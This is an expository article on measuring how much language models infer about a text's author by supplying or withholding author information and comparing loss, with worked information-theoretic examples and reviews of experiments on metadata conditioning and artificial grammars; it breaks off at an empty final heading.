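# Measuring author inference in language models by giving or withholding author information

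## How experiments give a model author information and measure the change in loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Large models get much of their ability from a long first stage of training on this task. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, call this stage pretraining. The model predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the text that actually followed more probable. This repeats across an enormous collection of writing.

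Millions of people produced that writing, and it seldom has labels identifying who wrote which part. But what comes next depends partly on the writer. A sentence that starts "For dinner I had" will probably end differently for a student in Manchester than for a rancher in Texas. Without a label, a model can only use the text so far to predict the ending. *Author inference* means using that text to narrow down who wrote it, or what the writer is like, in a way that changes the next prediction.

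Researchers can test for author inference by giving a model *author information* (a name, a speaker label, a profile, earlier writings or the publishing site) and measuring how much its predictions improve. The size of the improvement may indicate how much of the model's computation goes into inferring authors, but that depends on exactly what is measured and on what else the experimenter changes along with the author information.

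### Scoring a sentence by hand

Models handle text in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. After the words "So long and thanks for", an illustrative model in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. These products quickly become very small, so in practice people add logarithms instead. Each token's score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. The *loss*, or cross-entropy, is the average score per token.

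Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, compute the probability of "I want English food" from counts of questions people asked a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California. Their model predicts each word from only the one before it, which keeps the arithmetic short. A model that uses thousands of preceding words scores text the same way.

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
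| I | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| English | 0.0011 | 9.83 |
| food | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The probabilities of the five tokens multiply to 0.000031. This gives a total loss of about 15 bits, or 3 bits per token. About two thirds of the total comes from the word "English", because few people asked the guide for English food.

Now suppose the model also receives a label for the speaker, someone who asks about English food all the time, and the probability of "English" rises tenfold to 0.011. The loss on that word falls by 3.3 bits. If the loss on the other tokens stays the same, the average loss falls by 3.3 ÷ 5, or about 0.66 bits per token. This difference, the *loss gap*, is the loss without the author information minus the loss with it, on the same text tokens. Because the loss gap is an average, it doesn't show how unevenly the reduction is spread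 across tokens, and in this example all of it comes from one word.

Two other relevant quantities describe ideal predictors. The *identification cost* is the extra loss from having to work out the author instead of knowing the author from the start. The *inference benefit* is the reduction in loss from working out the author.

### Turning perplexities into bits

Many papers report *perplexity* instead of loss. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, and expresses the model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices. The restaurant request, at 3 bits per token, has a perplexity of 8. Lascarides's lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the example of 6 bits, a perplexity of 64.

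Since the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, and subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing, two perplexities convert to a loss gap like this:

loss gap in bits per token = log₂ (perplexity without ÷ perplexity with)

*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) reports a perplexity of 47.2 for predicting replies in Twitter conversations without information about who was replying, and 42.2 with it. The difference in loss is log₂(47.2/42.2) ≈ 0.16 bits per token.

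The formula uses only the ratio of the two perplexities, so a drop in perplexity points is hard to interpret without the starting perplexity. In the table below, the second row is the Twitter result and the other rows are invented for comparison.

| Perplexity without | Perplexity with | Drop in points | Loss gap in bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 47.2 | 42.2 | 5 | 0.16 |
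| 200 | 195 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 9.5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0.16 |

A five-point fall in perplexity can equal a whole bit or almost nothing, depending on where it starts, and a one-point fall near the bottom of the scale can equal a five-point fall in the forties. Percentages are safer to compare, because a given percentage fall in perplexity is always the same number of bits. Some papers report the loss itself in natural logarithms, which can be converted to bits by dividing by 0.693.

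Even a loss given in bits is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. Lascarides says there is no way to tell whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 is good, since some kinds of language are more predictable than others. Measuring the loss with and without author information on the same text removes this problem within an experiment, but it returns when someone compares a gap from tweets with a gap from news articles. Models also split text into tokens differently. A model that splits words into more pieces spreads the same total reduction in loss over more tokens, so its gap per token is smaller.

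### Four designs, and what else each one changes

The most direct comparison runs one trained model twice on the same text, once with the author information and once without. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) did this in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* with Grover, a model for news articles. Both runs use the same parameters, so a difference in training cannot explain a difference in loss. But the run with the authors' names also included the headline, the date and the publisher's web domain, and a headline reveals much of an article's content regardless of who wrote it.

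Adding or removing author information also changes the format of the input. A model trained only on articles with headers would probably do badly on one without a header, whether or not the author mattered. Zellers and colleagues guarded against this during training by deleting individual fields at random 10 percent of the time, and everything except the article body 35 percent of the time. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025), which used artificial text, also kept the input length constant by replacing withheld information with filler tokens, because earlier research had suggested that even tokens without content may influence learning. Another control would be to supply a wrong author in the same format. If the loss fell just as far, the fall would not depend on who wrote the text.

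Another approach is to train two models on the same documents, attaching the information to the documents for only one of them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, did this with web addresses, which are a kind of *metadata* (facts about a document stored outside its text). Comparing two models can show how the information affects learning, which a single model cannot show, but the two may differ in anything that training affects. Some of the difference is due to chance, since two runs on identical data can end up with different parameters if they start from different random values. Repeated runs would show how much chance matters, but pretraining is expensive, and Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. They argue from a separate check that the variation should be low.

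Some of the difference may be systematic, which is a bigger problem for studying author inference. A model that is given the source throughout training has less need to learn to recognise sources from wording. Higuchi and colleagues found that, on their artificial data, models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the hidden source from short prompts. A model trained with source information and one trained without it can therefore differ in the ability the experiment is meant to measure.

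In the Twitter experiment, Li and colleagues gave each speaker a *vector*, a list of numbers that training adjusts together with the rest of the model, and fed it into the network at every step of the reply. They supplied no names or descriptions, and nobody annotated the speakers' ages or home towns. The vector comes to reflect whatever helps to predict that person's replies. The model with speaker information has more parameters than the comparison model, because it adds a vector for each of 74,003 users and the connections that carry it into the network. The two models also come from separate training runs. A vector fitted to someone's past replies can store favourite subjects, stock phrases and the name of a city, so it is closer to a compressed record of the person's conversation than to a name. A speaker who never appeared in training has no vector.

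Giving the model earlier texts by the same author avoids that last limitation, because the model needs no identifier and the author need not appear in its training data. The experimenter places these texts in the *context*, the text the model can use when predicting. In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) built a model that processes a user's social media posts in chronological order, in up to eight blocks of 1,024 tokens, and carries a summary from each block into the next. They tested it on users who were not in the training data.

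But earlier posts also reveal what the person has been discussing, what events are going on and how people write on that platform. Some of this would help predict the next post even if somebody else had written the earlier ones. To separate the effect of knowing the author from the effect of this other information, the comparison should be with the same amount of text by other people on the same subjects, rather than with no extra text. Soni and colleagues compared their model with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, further trained on the same posts. That baseline processed messages one at a time and had no mechanism for carrying a summary forward, so the amount of context, the architecture and the form of the training examples all changed together.

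### Which tokens to count

A model also assigns probabilities to the tokens of a name or web address placed before a text, and including those tokens in the loss would spoil the comparison. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) puts a header with the web address, country and continent before each news article. In its sample document, "Asia" adds almost nothing to the loss after "Japan", while the article number in the web address may be close to unpredictable.

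Suppose an article has 100 tokens with a loss of 3 bits each, and a 10-token header does nothing to help predict them. If the header tokens have a loss of 0.1 bits each, the average over all 110 tokens is 2.74 bits, and the header appears to have helped by 0.26 bits per token. If they have a loss of 8 bits each, the average is 3.45 bits, and the header appears to have done harm. Both changes come entirely from averaging in the header tokens, because the loss on the article stays at 3 bits per token.

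The loss gap excludes the loss on the author information itself and measures only how much that information reduces the loss on the text. Including the loss on an author's name would hide its benefit, even if the comparison used total loss instead of average loss. A name and a text together are never more probable than the text alone, so for any predictor with consistent probabilities, their total loss is at least as high as the loss on the text alone. The comparison would therefore never show a reduction, however useful the name was.

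Zellers and colleagues computed perplexity over the article body alone. Mukherjee and colleagues left out the metadata tokens so that an improvement would reflect better prediction of content, not memorised headers. Whether to train on the header tokens is a separate decision. Gao and colleagues excluded them from the training loss because training on them slightly lowered performance on later tasks in preliminary experiments.

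### Information in training and information at evaluation

An experimenter can supply metadata during training, during evaluation, at both times or at neither. Mukherjee and colleagues label these conditions with T for training and I for inference, each marked plus if metadata is supplied and minus if it is not. "Inference" here means using the trained model, not inferring an author.

A model trained and evaluated with metadata could learn what the metadata predicts and has it available at evaluation. A model trained and evaluated without metadata is an ordinary language model. A model trained with metadata but evaluated without it lacks a cue it had in training. A model trained without metadata but evaluated with it sees a kind of header that was absent from its training. The header may still help, because "Japan" is an ordinary word that appears in news articles, whereas an arbitrary code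 for the same country would not help.

Supplying metadata in training and supplying it at evaluation can have quite different effects on the loss. Higuchi and colleagues found no significant difference in loss between models trained with and without metadata when they withheld it at evaluation. When they supplied it at evaluation, the models trained with it had a substantially lower loss. An experimenter who ran only the evaluations without metadata would have missed this difference.

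The measured change in loss also depends on which two conditions an experimenter compares. Comparing a model trained and evaluated with metadata to one trained and evaluated without it combines the effect of training with metadata and the effect of having it during evaluation. Evaluating the same metadata-trained model with and without metadata isolates the second effect, provided the model can handle its absence. Gao and colleagues found that models trained only on documents with addresses got worse when the addresses were removed, so they ran the last 10 percent of training on documents without them. Without some such step, the loss without metadata is too high, and part of the gap comes from the model's trouble with an unfamiliar format.

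## What the loss gap measures, worked out for two writers

Even an experiment with none of these faults would not establish what its loss gap measured. An invented case with two writers helps because it can be solved exactly. Every token is a single letter. Writer 1 produces "a" 90 percent of the time and "b" otherwise, and writer 2 does the reverse. A fair coin decides who writes the text, and that writer chooses each letter independently of the earlier ones.

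The predictors in this case are ideal, meaning they have exact information about both writers' habits and make no arithmetic errors. They differ in whether they are given the result of the coin toss and in whether they try to infer it.

### Three ideal predictors

The *known-author predictor* is told the result of the toss before the text begins. If writer 1 produces the text, the predictor gives "a" a probability of 0.9 every time. Its loss is 0.152 bits on each "a" and 3.322 bits on each "b", which averages 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per letter. No predictor can do better on average, because the writer's choices are random.

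The *non-updating predictor* isn't given the result and doesn't infer it from the text. At every letter, it averages the two writers' probabilities, weighted by the starting odds, which gives (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Its loss is exactly 1 bit per letter, even after fifty a's in a row.

The *updating predictor* also starts with even odds, but after each letter it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on each writer by the probability of that letter under that writer. Its loss on the first letter is 1 bit. If the letter is "a", the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of writer 1, and the probability of a second "a" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The average loss on the second letter is therefore 0.680 bits. In 82 percent of texts the first two letters match, so the odds become 81 to 1 and the average loss on the third letter is 0.499 bits. In the other 18 percent the first two letters differ,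 so the odds return to even and the loss on the third letter is 1 bit. Across all texts, the average loss on the third letter is 0.589 bits.

| Letter | Non-updating | Updating | Known-author | Identification cost | Inference benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.120 | 0.411 |
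| 4 | 1 | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.060 | 0.471 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.000 | 0.531 |

The identification cost (updating loss minus known-author loss) shrinks as the inference benefit (non-updating loss minus updating loss) grows. At every letter they add up to 0.531 bits, which is how much knowing the writer lowers the loss compared with never working out who the writer is.

The first four letters contribute 0.92 bits of identification cost, and all later letters together contribute less than 0.08, however long the text. Over 100 letters the identification cost is therefore at most 0.01 bits per letter, and the inference benefit is at least 0.52.

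Suppose a researcher gives the updating predictor the writer's name and measures the loss gap. For an ideal predictor, the gap equals the extra loss from having to identify the writer from the text, so the researcher finds 0.01 bits per letter, about 2 percent of the loss. Without inferring the author at all, the predictor's loss would more than double, so the small gap doesn't show that the inference matters little in this text.

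The gap can also be small when inferring the author helps very little. If writer 1 produces "a" 55 percent of the time and writer 2 produces it 45 percent of the time, the gap over 100 letters is about 0.005 bits per letter and the inference benefit is about 0.002. Between these two cases, the gap changes by a factor of two and the benefit by a factor of more than two hundred.

These figures are all calculated from Bayes' rule, but an experiment has also tested nearly the same problem. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers (the type of neural network behind most large language models) on sequences from two biased coins. Each sequence came from one coin, and the model had no label showing which. As training went on, the average loss at each position approached the curve calculated for an ideal updating predictor.

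### A ceiling on the gap

The total of 1 bit in the two-writer case is an instance of a general result. For a text with author A and tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the average difference in loss between the updating and the known-author predictor at position t is the *mutual information* between A and xₜ, given the earlier tokens. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. It is the same in both directions, so learning the author's name reduces uncertainty about the token, on average, by as much as learning the token reduces uncertainty about the author.

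The contributions of the individual tokens add up to the mutual information between the author and the whole text:

loss gap summed over the text = I(A; text) = H(A) − H(A | text)

H(A) is the *entropy* of the author label, the average number of bits needed to specify the author before seeing any text. H(A | text) is the average number still needed after seeing the text. Since H(A | text) cannot be negative, the summed gap cannot exceed H(A). H(A) is 1 bit for two equally likely writers and log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, for a million. Even with a million, the gap averages at most 0.02 bits per token over an article of 1,000 tokens. The limit is lower if some authors are more likely than others.

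Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, prove this identity for an optimal predictor, which uses Bayes' rule to learn about a hidden variable from a stream of data. They show that its average extra loss, compared with a "clairvoyant" predictor that knows the hidden variable, equals the mutual information between the variable and the stream, divided by the stream's length. They also give the entropy ceiling for discrete variables. They don't discuss authors. This section applies their theorem by treating the author as the hidden variable.

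A related bound holds for each individual text. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) starts from the fact that an updating predictor's probability for a text is a weighted sum over the sources on its list. The sum is at least as large as the true source's term, so the updating predictor's total loss exceeds the known-author predictor's by at most log₂(1 ÷ starting probability of the true author). This bound is about 20 bits for an author who wrote one in a million documents and about 30 bits for an author who wrote one in a billion.

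The gap can be negative on a single text, although its average over many texts must be zero or more. If writer 1 starts with "bbb", the known-author predictor's loss is about 10 bits and the updating predictor's is about 1.5, because the updating predictor quickly shifts probability to the wrong writer and so gives later b's a higher probability.

The inference benefit has no such ceiling. In the two-writer case, it is 52 bits over 100 letters and 530 bits over 1,000. It keeps growing because the predictor uses the one bit it learns about the writer on every later letter. The summed gap stays at 1 bit, so the gap per letter is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the text. This is another reason not to compare a gap from tweets with a gap from articles.

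The ceiling depends on everything the experimenter supplies. If the header contains a headline and a date as well as a name, the ceiling is the entropy of the whole header, and a headline can easily have more entropy than a name.

### Unfamiliar writers

The 20-bit ceiling rests on the strong assumption that the author comes from a fixed list of people whose writing the predictor already knows. If the predictor has never encountered someone's work, their name provides almost no information about how they write, and the evidence can't identify someone who isn't on the list.

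An unfamiliar writer is better described by traits that vary by degree, such as sentence length or how often the person swears. Hutter shows that the total extra loss then has no fixed cap and, under some regularity conditions, grows roughly as (d ÷ 2) × log n for d continuous traits and n tokens. Each doubling of the text adds about d ÷ 2 bits, or 5 bits for ten traits. The average per token still falls towards zero, because the logarithm grows more slowly than the text.

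Riechers and colleagues found the one-trait version of this in their coin experiments. They trained transformers on sequences from many coins with evenly spaced biases, so the model had to estimate a bias rather than choose between two. The extra loss at position ℓ approached 1 ÷ (2ℓ) in natural-log units, or about 0.72 ÷ ℓ bits. Adding this up over the positions gives half the logarithm of the length, which matches Hutter's formula for d = 1. When they tested such models on a fair coin, the loss rose at first because the early flips made the coin look biased.

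When an experiment supplies a person's earlier texts, those texts contain evidence about the person's traits, and no list of authors limits how much they can help. But if the traits are the only connection between the old texts and the new one, the old texts can't help more than exact knowledge of the traits would. In practice, old posts also reveal subjects and events, so this limit may not hold. *Universal Compression of a Mixture of Parametric Sources with Side Information* (2014) reports a similar result for data compression, where the best performance with side information corresponds to knowing which source produced the data.

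### What changes with trained models

An ideal predictor uses all the evidence a text contains about its author. A trained network has limited size and training, so it may be unable to use some of that evidence.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that allows for this. They start from a set of predictors, V, that an observer with limited resources could use. The *usable information* in X about Y is the lowest average loss on Y that any predictor in V can reach without X, minus the lowest that any predictor in V can reach with X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

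Their main example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so its mutual information with the sender's plans is as high as that of the plain text. For a reader with realistic computing power, its usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the message raises its usable information, although no processing can raise its mutual information with the plans.

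The loss gap in a language model measures the usable information in the author label beyond what the model can already use from the text. *Conditional probing* (2021) defines this quantity in general. It gives two predictors the same baseline and only one of them the additional input, so information they can already use from the baseline isn't counted. For the loss gap, the baseline is the text so far and the additional input is the author label. The label can help even if it repeats something in the text, as long as the model couldn't use the text's version. For example, an article's style might identify its author beyond doubt to a specialist, but if the model can't pick up on the style, the name still helps it predict the text.

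The two-writer case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly but can use only the last few letters, and that it becomes the known-author predictor when it receives the label. These are the averages over 100 letters:

| Earlier letters it uses | Loss without the label | Loss gap | Loss saved by inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.000 |
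| The last one | 0.683 | 0.214 | 0.317 |
| The last two | 0.594 | 0.125 | 0.406 |
| All of them | 0.479 | 0.010 | 0.521 |

The better a predictor is at working out who the writer is, the smaller its loss gap. A predictor that does no author inference has the largest gap. A smaller gap in a newer model could therefore mean that the model is better at inferring authors.

More generally, the measured gap breaks down like this:

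measured gap = identification cost + excess loss without the label − excess loss with the label

"Excess loss" means the model's loss minus that of the matching ideal predictor. The equation follows arithmetically from the definitions and doesn't come from Xu and colleagues. Any weakness that raises both losses equally cancels out. Failures to infer the author raise only the loss without the label, so they widen the gap. Trouble using the label narrows the gap and can make it negative.

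Usable information can't be negative. Xu and colleagues require that, for any prediction an observer can make with the additional input, V also contains a predictor that makes the same prediction and ignores that input. The best predictor with the input is therefore at least as good as the best one without it. Trained networks don't have this guarantee, because each one only approximates the best predictor in V.

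Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate usable information by training two models, one with the input and one with an empty string in its place. They note that an estimate from a finite dataset can differ from the true value, and that the value for a single example can be negative. They also found that the estimate is sensitive to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). They trained four models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the data, the estimated usable information was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak, because the models had become less sure of the right answers well before they started to get them wrong. A model that overfits to author labels could show a shrinking loss gap for the same reason.

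Measured gaps are sometimes close to zero, and they can be negative. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight kinds of text, such as court opinions and Reddit comments, and compared ordinary models with ones that received a token naming the kind. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average perplexity was 13.6 without the token and 13.4 with it, a gap of about 0.02 bits per token. At 350 million parameters, it was 15.8 without and 15.9 with, a gap of about −0.01. (Both conversions are approximate because the published figures are averages of perplexities.) Differences this small could be due to chance variation between training runs, and the tokens name sources of text rather than authors.

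### The best case for reading the gap as inference

Jeon and Van Roy's theorem is also the best argument for using the gap to measure author inference. In their account, a predictor can gain information about the hidden variable only by making errors on predictions that depend on it. An optimal predictor never repeats a mistake, so its total extra loss equals the total information it gains. In the two-writer case, the predictor gains 1 bit by learning which writer it is reading, and the summed gap approaches 1 bit. For an ideal predictor, the gap is therefore exactly the right measure if author inference means the number of bits the predictor learns about the author's identity.

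This reading holds only for an ideal predictor. The non-updating predictor has a summed gap of 53 bits over 100 letters but has learned nothing about the writer. We can't tell from the average gap alone whether a model has learned about the writer, but there are two ways to find out more.

One option is to measure the gap at each position in the text. For the two writers, an ideal predictor's gap falls from 0.531 bits at the first letter to almost nothing after ten or so, while the non-updating predictor's gap stays at 0.531. So a gap that shrinks along the text is some evidence that the model is inferring the information the label would have provided. It is harder to say how fast the gap should shrink in real writing. Riechers and colleagues could compute the ideal curve because they had designed the coins. They describe natural text as a hierarchy of things to resolve, including language,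 genre, author and attitude, and nobody has an exact probability model of those.

The other check uses the ceiling and follows from Hutter's inequality, which holds for any set of predictions, including a trained model's own predictions under different author labels. If the summed gap on a document exceeds log₂(1 ÷ starting probability of its author), the model could have had a lower loss without the label by running under every label and weighting the results by Bayes' rule. Part of the gap must therefore come from something other than the loss required to identify the author, such as a failure to infer or trouble with unlabeled input.

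Even for an ideal predictor, the number of bits learned about the author doesn't indicate how much the predictions depend on that information. In the two-writer case, the predictor learns one bit about the author and saves 52 bits over 100 letters. With the 55 percent and 45 percent writers, it learns about half a bit over the same length and saves only a quarter of a bit. The inference benefit better measures how much author inference contributes to prediction, since it compares prediction with inference to prediction without it.

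### Bits saved and computation spent

The inference benefit measures loss, not the amount of computation. In the two-writer case, the odds on writer 1 are always 9 raised to the power of (number of a's minus number of b's), so the updating predictor needs only a running count of that difference. Keeping this count saves an average of 0.52 bits per letter over 100 letters.

A small saving can also take a lot of computation. Suppose every text began with the writer's name in a strong cipher, and the two writers then wrote almost identically. A predictor that broke the cipher would do an enormous amount of computation to save a tiny fraction of a bit per letter. Since a large saving can come from little computation, no conversion rate between bits and computation holds in general.

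*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related distinction between the part of data that an observer with limited computing power can't predict and the structure that the observer can extract. It calls the measure of this structure "epiplexity". Random letters have a high loss but no structure to learn, so the loss doesn't show how much a model has learned. But epiplexity is also a measure of information, and wouldn't show how much of a network's activity goes into inferring authors.

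It may not be possible to attribute a given computation to author inference alone. Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer on two artificial sources, one that mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and one that mentioned "Mr. Wonka". The model learned to predict the right name after that name had appeared once. They explain this by *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Looking up the word after the last "Mr." has the same effect on the loss as working out which source the text comes from. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell such mechanisms apart, for instance with probes (small classifiers trained on its internal activations).

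### Why author, topic and date don't add up

Loss gaps measured separately for the author, the topic and the date can't each be presented as a share of the loss. Two small examples show why.

Suppose one columnist writes only about cricket and another only about chess, and the next word is "wicket" or "pawn" depending on the subject. If the earlier text gives no clue, giving the model the author's name reduces the loss on that word by 1 bit, and so does giving it the topic. Giving it both also reduces the loss by 1 bit, so the two separate gaps add up to twice the real reduction.

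Now suppose two columnists support rival teams, and each team wins half of the matches between them. Each columnist opens a match report with "Joy" if their team won and "Gloom" if it lost. Neither the author's name nor the date alone helps to predict the first word, even for a predictor that has memorized every result. Given both, that predictor can determine the word, so the separate gaps are zero and the joint gap is 1 bit.

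The chain rule for mutual information, which Jeon and Van Roy list among their basic results, gives the correct sum for ideal predictors:

gap for author and topic = gap for topic + gap for author when the topic is already known

The last term can be smaller or larger than the gap for the author alone. The share of the reduction attributed to the author therefore depends on whether the experimenter supplies the author first or second, and no order is the correct one. The application to author, topic and date is a derivation that needs only the chain rule.

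Dividing a gap by the total loss is also a problem because the loss is what remains after the model has used everything it could infer from the text. Successful author inference has already reduced the loss, so its effect can't be measured as a share of the remaining loss.

### Estimating the inference benefit by averaging over labels

The usual experiments don't measure the non-updating predictor's loss, but a model trained with author labels could supply an estimate, using a procedure derived from the definitions. At each token, the model runs on the same text many times, each time with a different author label drawn at the starting odds. The loss of the average probability it gives to the actual next token approximates the non-updating predictor's loss, because the odds on the labels never change. Subtracting the model's loss without a label from this result estimates how much author inference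 lowers the loss. The same runs can approximate the updating predictor if each label is weighted by how well the model has predicted the text so far with that label.

Gururangan and colleagues did something close to this with their DEMix model, which has a separate set of layers, or *expert*, for each of their eight kinds of training text. They tested it on eight other kinds that it was not trained on, including tweets and commercial contracts. For the largest model, a simple average of the experts' predictions had a perplexity of 20.1. Using Bayes' rule to update the experts' weights lowered the perplexity to 17.1. The difference is about 0.23 bits per token, roughly ten times the gap of 0.02 from naming the source.

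The comparison is only an analogy. The gap of 0.02 comes from a different model and from familiar kinds of text, and none of the experts was the true source of the new text. The two ways of combining the experts also differ in more than their weights, because the simple average combines finished predictions while the weighted version mixes the experts' outputs inside the network. But the procedure is clearly feasible, at least for eight labels.

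Computing the non-updating loss with thousands of authors would take a lot of computation, so a researcher would have to sample the labels. If a word is likely only under a few rare authors, most small samples will miss those authors and make the word look less probable than it is. This biases the estimated non-updating loss upward, and therefore the estimated benefit too.

A more serious problem is that the procedure relies on the model's predictions under *false* labels. The non-updating predictor requires predictions of how each of the other authors would continue this text. But the model was trained only on true labels, and may discount a label that the text contradicts. For example, if twenty a's in a row are labeled "writer 2", the correct probability of another "a" is still 0.1. A model that overrides the label would give 0.9, the same as under the label "writer 1". The average over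 both labels would then be 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the estimated inference benefit would drop to about zero, even though the model was inferring the writer very well. The contradiction could also make the model's predictions worse than those of any real author, which would push the estimate too high.

Separate experts probably reduce the first of these errors, because the label decides which parameters the model uses. When Gururangan and colleagues switched off the expert for the kind of text they were testing, average perplexity in their smallest model rose from 18.2 to 28.5, so the remaining experts couldn't make up for the missing one. A model that receives the author's name at the top of the document uses the same parameters for every name. Before trusting a label-averaged estimate from such a model, a researcher could put false names on long documents and check whether the loss stays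 higher than with the true name or falls back as evidence against the label accumulates.

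## Artificial grammars where the hidden source is known

Nobody knows exactly how much a passage of human writing reveals about its author. If a model predicts better once it has the author's name, it may have failed to use clues in the text, or the text may have contained none. Higuchi and colleagues avoided this problem by generating text from 32 artificial sources, so they knew which source had produced each text and every rule that source followed.

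### How a grammar generates text

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for replacing symbols. The rules replace a single starting symbol with several others, then replace each of those, until only the symbols of the finished text remain. In a *probabilistic* grammar, each rule has a probability, and these probabilities determine how likely every text is. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out that such grammars can link symbols that are arbitrarily far apart. Human languages do this too, for example when a verb has to agree with its subject no matter how many words separate them.

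In one example grammar, the starting symbol S always becomes A B. The grammar has two sets of rules for replacing A and B, and a fair coin flip decides which set applies to the whole text. Within each set, A and B each have two equally likely replacements.

| | A becomes | B becomes | Possible texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule set 1 | 00 or 111 | 01 or 101 | 0001, 00101, 11101, 111101 |
| Rule set 2 | 00 or 011 | 10 or 100 | 0010, 00100, 01110, 011100 |

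The four texts under rule set 1 come from a small example by Higuchi and colleagues, and rule set 2 was made up for comparison.

The hidden rule set corresponds to the author. A text that starts with 1 can only come from rule set 1, but one that starts with 00 is equally likely to come from either. After 00, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability under rule set 1 and always 1 under rule set 2, so an ideal updating predictor gives 1 a probability of 0.75. If a 1 follows, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of rule set 2. Both sets require a 0 after 001, so knowing the rule set doesn't help predict that symbol. It helps a lot with the symbol after that, because rule set 1 requires a 1 there and rule set 2 never allows one.

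Every complete text reveals its rule set, so an ideal predictor's loss gap adds up to exactly 1 bit, the entropy of the coin toss. Averaged over all texts, and counting the end of a text as a symbol, the first five positions contribute 0.31, 0.19, 0.16, 0.00 and 0.34 bits. Unlike the gap for the two writers, this gap doesn't shrink steadily from one position to the next, because knowing the source helps predict some symbols more than others.

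### Thirty-two sources

Higuchi and colleagues used larger grammars that work the same way, with five rounds of replacement. Each round turns every symbol into two or three new ones, so a finished text has between 32 (2⁵) and 243 (3⁵) symbols. Each round uses one of two equally likely rule sets, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible sources. The metadata for a text lists which rule set each round used.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already built grammars of this type in *Physics of Language Models*. These grammars produce sentences of hundreds of tokens that are ambiguous when read a few symbols at a time, and the paper found that GPT-style models could learn them accurately. Higuchi and colleagues added the alternative rule sets, which make the task harder because a model has to learn 32 overlapping grammars without being told which one applies.

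They trained 12-layer transformers that differed only in how much metadata they received: none, the first choice, the first three choices or all five. The models with metadata received it for a random half of their training texts and filler tokens in its place for the rest. So even the model that received all five choices had to predict half of its training texts without metadata, and could lower its loss on those texts by inferring the source. They computed the loss only on the text's symbols and end marker.

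### How large the gap could be

All the models had about the same loss when evaluated without metadata, but supplying it substantially lowered the loss of those trained with it. The entropy ceiling limits how much of this reduction can come from removing unavoidable uncertainty about the source. Five equally likely binary choices carry 5 bits, so not having the metadata would add at most 5 bits per text to the loss of an ideal predictor that knew all 32 grammars. The average text has 2.5⁵, or about 98, symbols if rules with two and three symbols are equally common.

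| Choices supplied | Sources still possible | Ceiling in bits per text | Per symbol, shortest text (32) | Per symbol, average text (98) | Per symbol, longest text (243) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.021 |

With all five choices supplied, the average gap can be at most about 0.05 bits per symbol, or 0.035 in natural-log units. The models' loss without metadata is around 0.75 at later positions, probably in natural-log units, so that maximum is about 5 percent of the loss. A reduction of that size could easily look substantial on a graph.

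Higuchi and colleagues plot the two losses as curves and don't state the final values. If the curves for full metadata end more than about 0.035 apart, the extra loss from having to identify the source can't explain the whole gap, and part of it must come from the model's failure to use clues in the text. The model trained without metadata had the same loss, so it would then also be worse than an ideal predictor.

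An exact answer is possible because a parsing algorithm can calculate the probability of a complete text under each of the 32 grammars. The probability under the true grammar gives the known-author predictor's total loss, and the average probability under all 32 gives the updating predictor's. Higuchi and colleagues used a parsing algorithm only to check whether texts were grammatical. The same texts could be used to calculate how much of the measured gap comes from failed inference, which is impossible with human writing.

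### What the probes found

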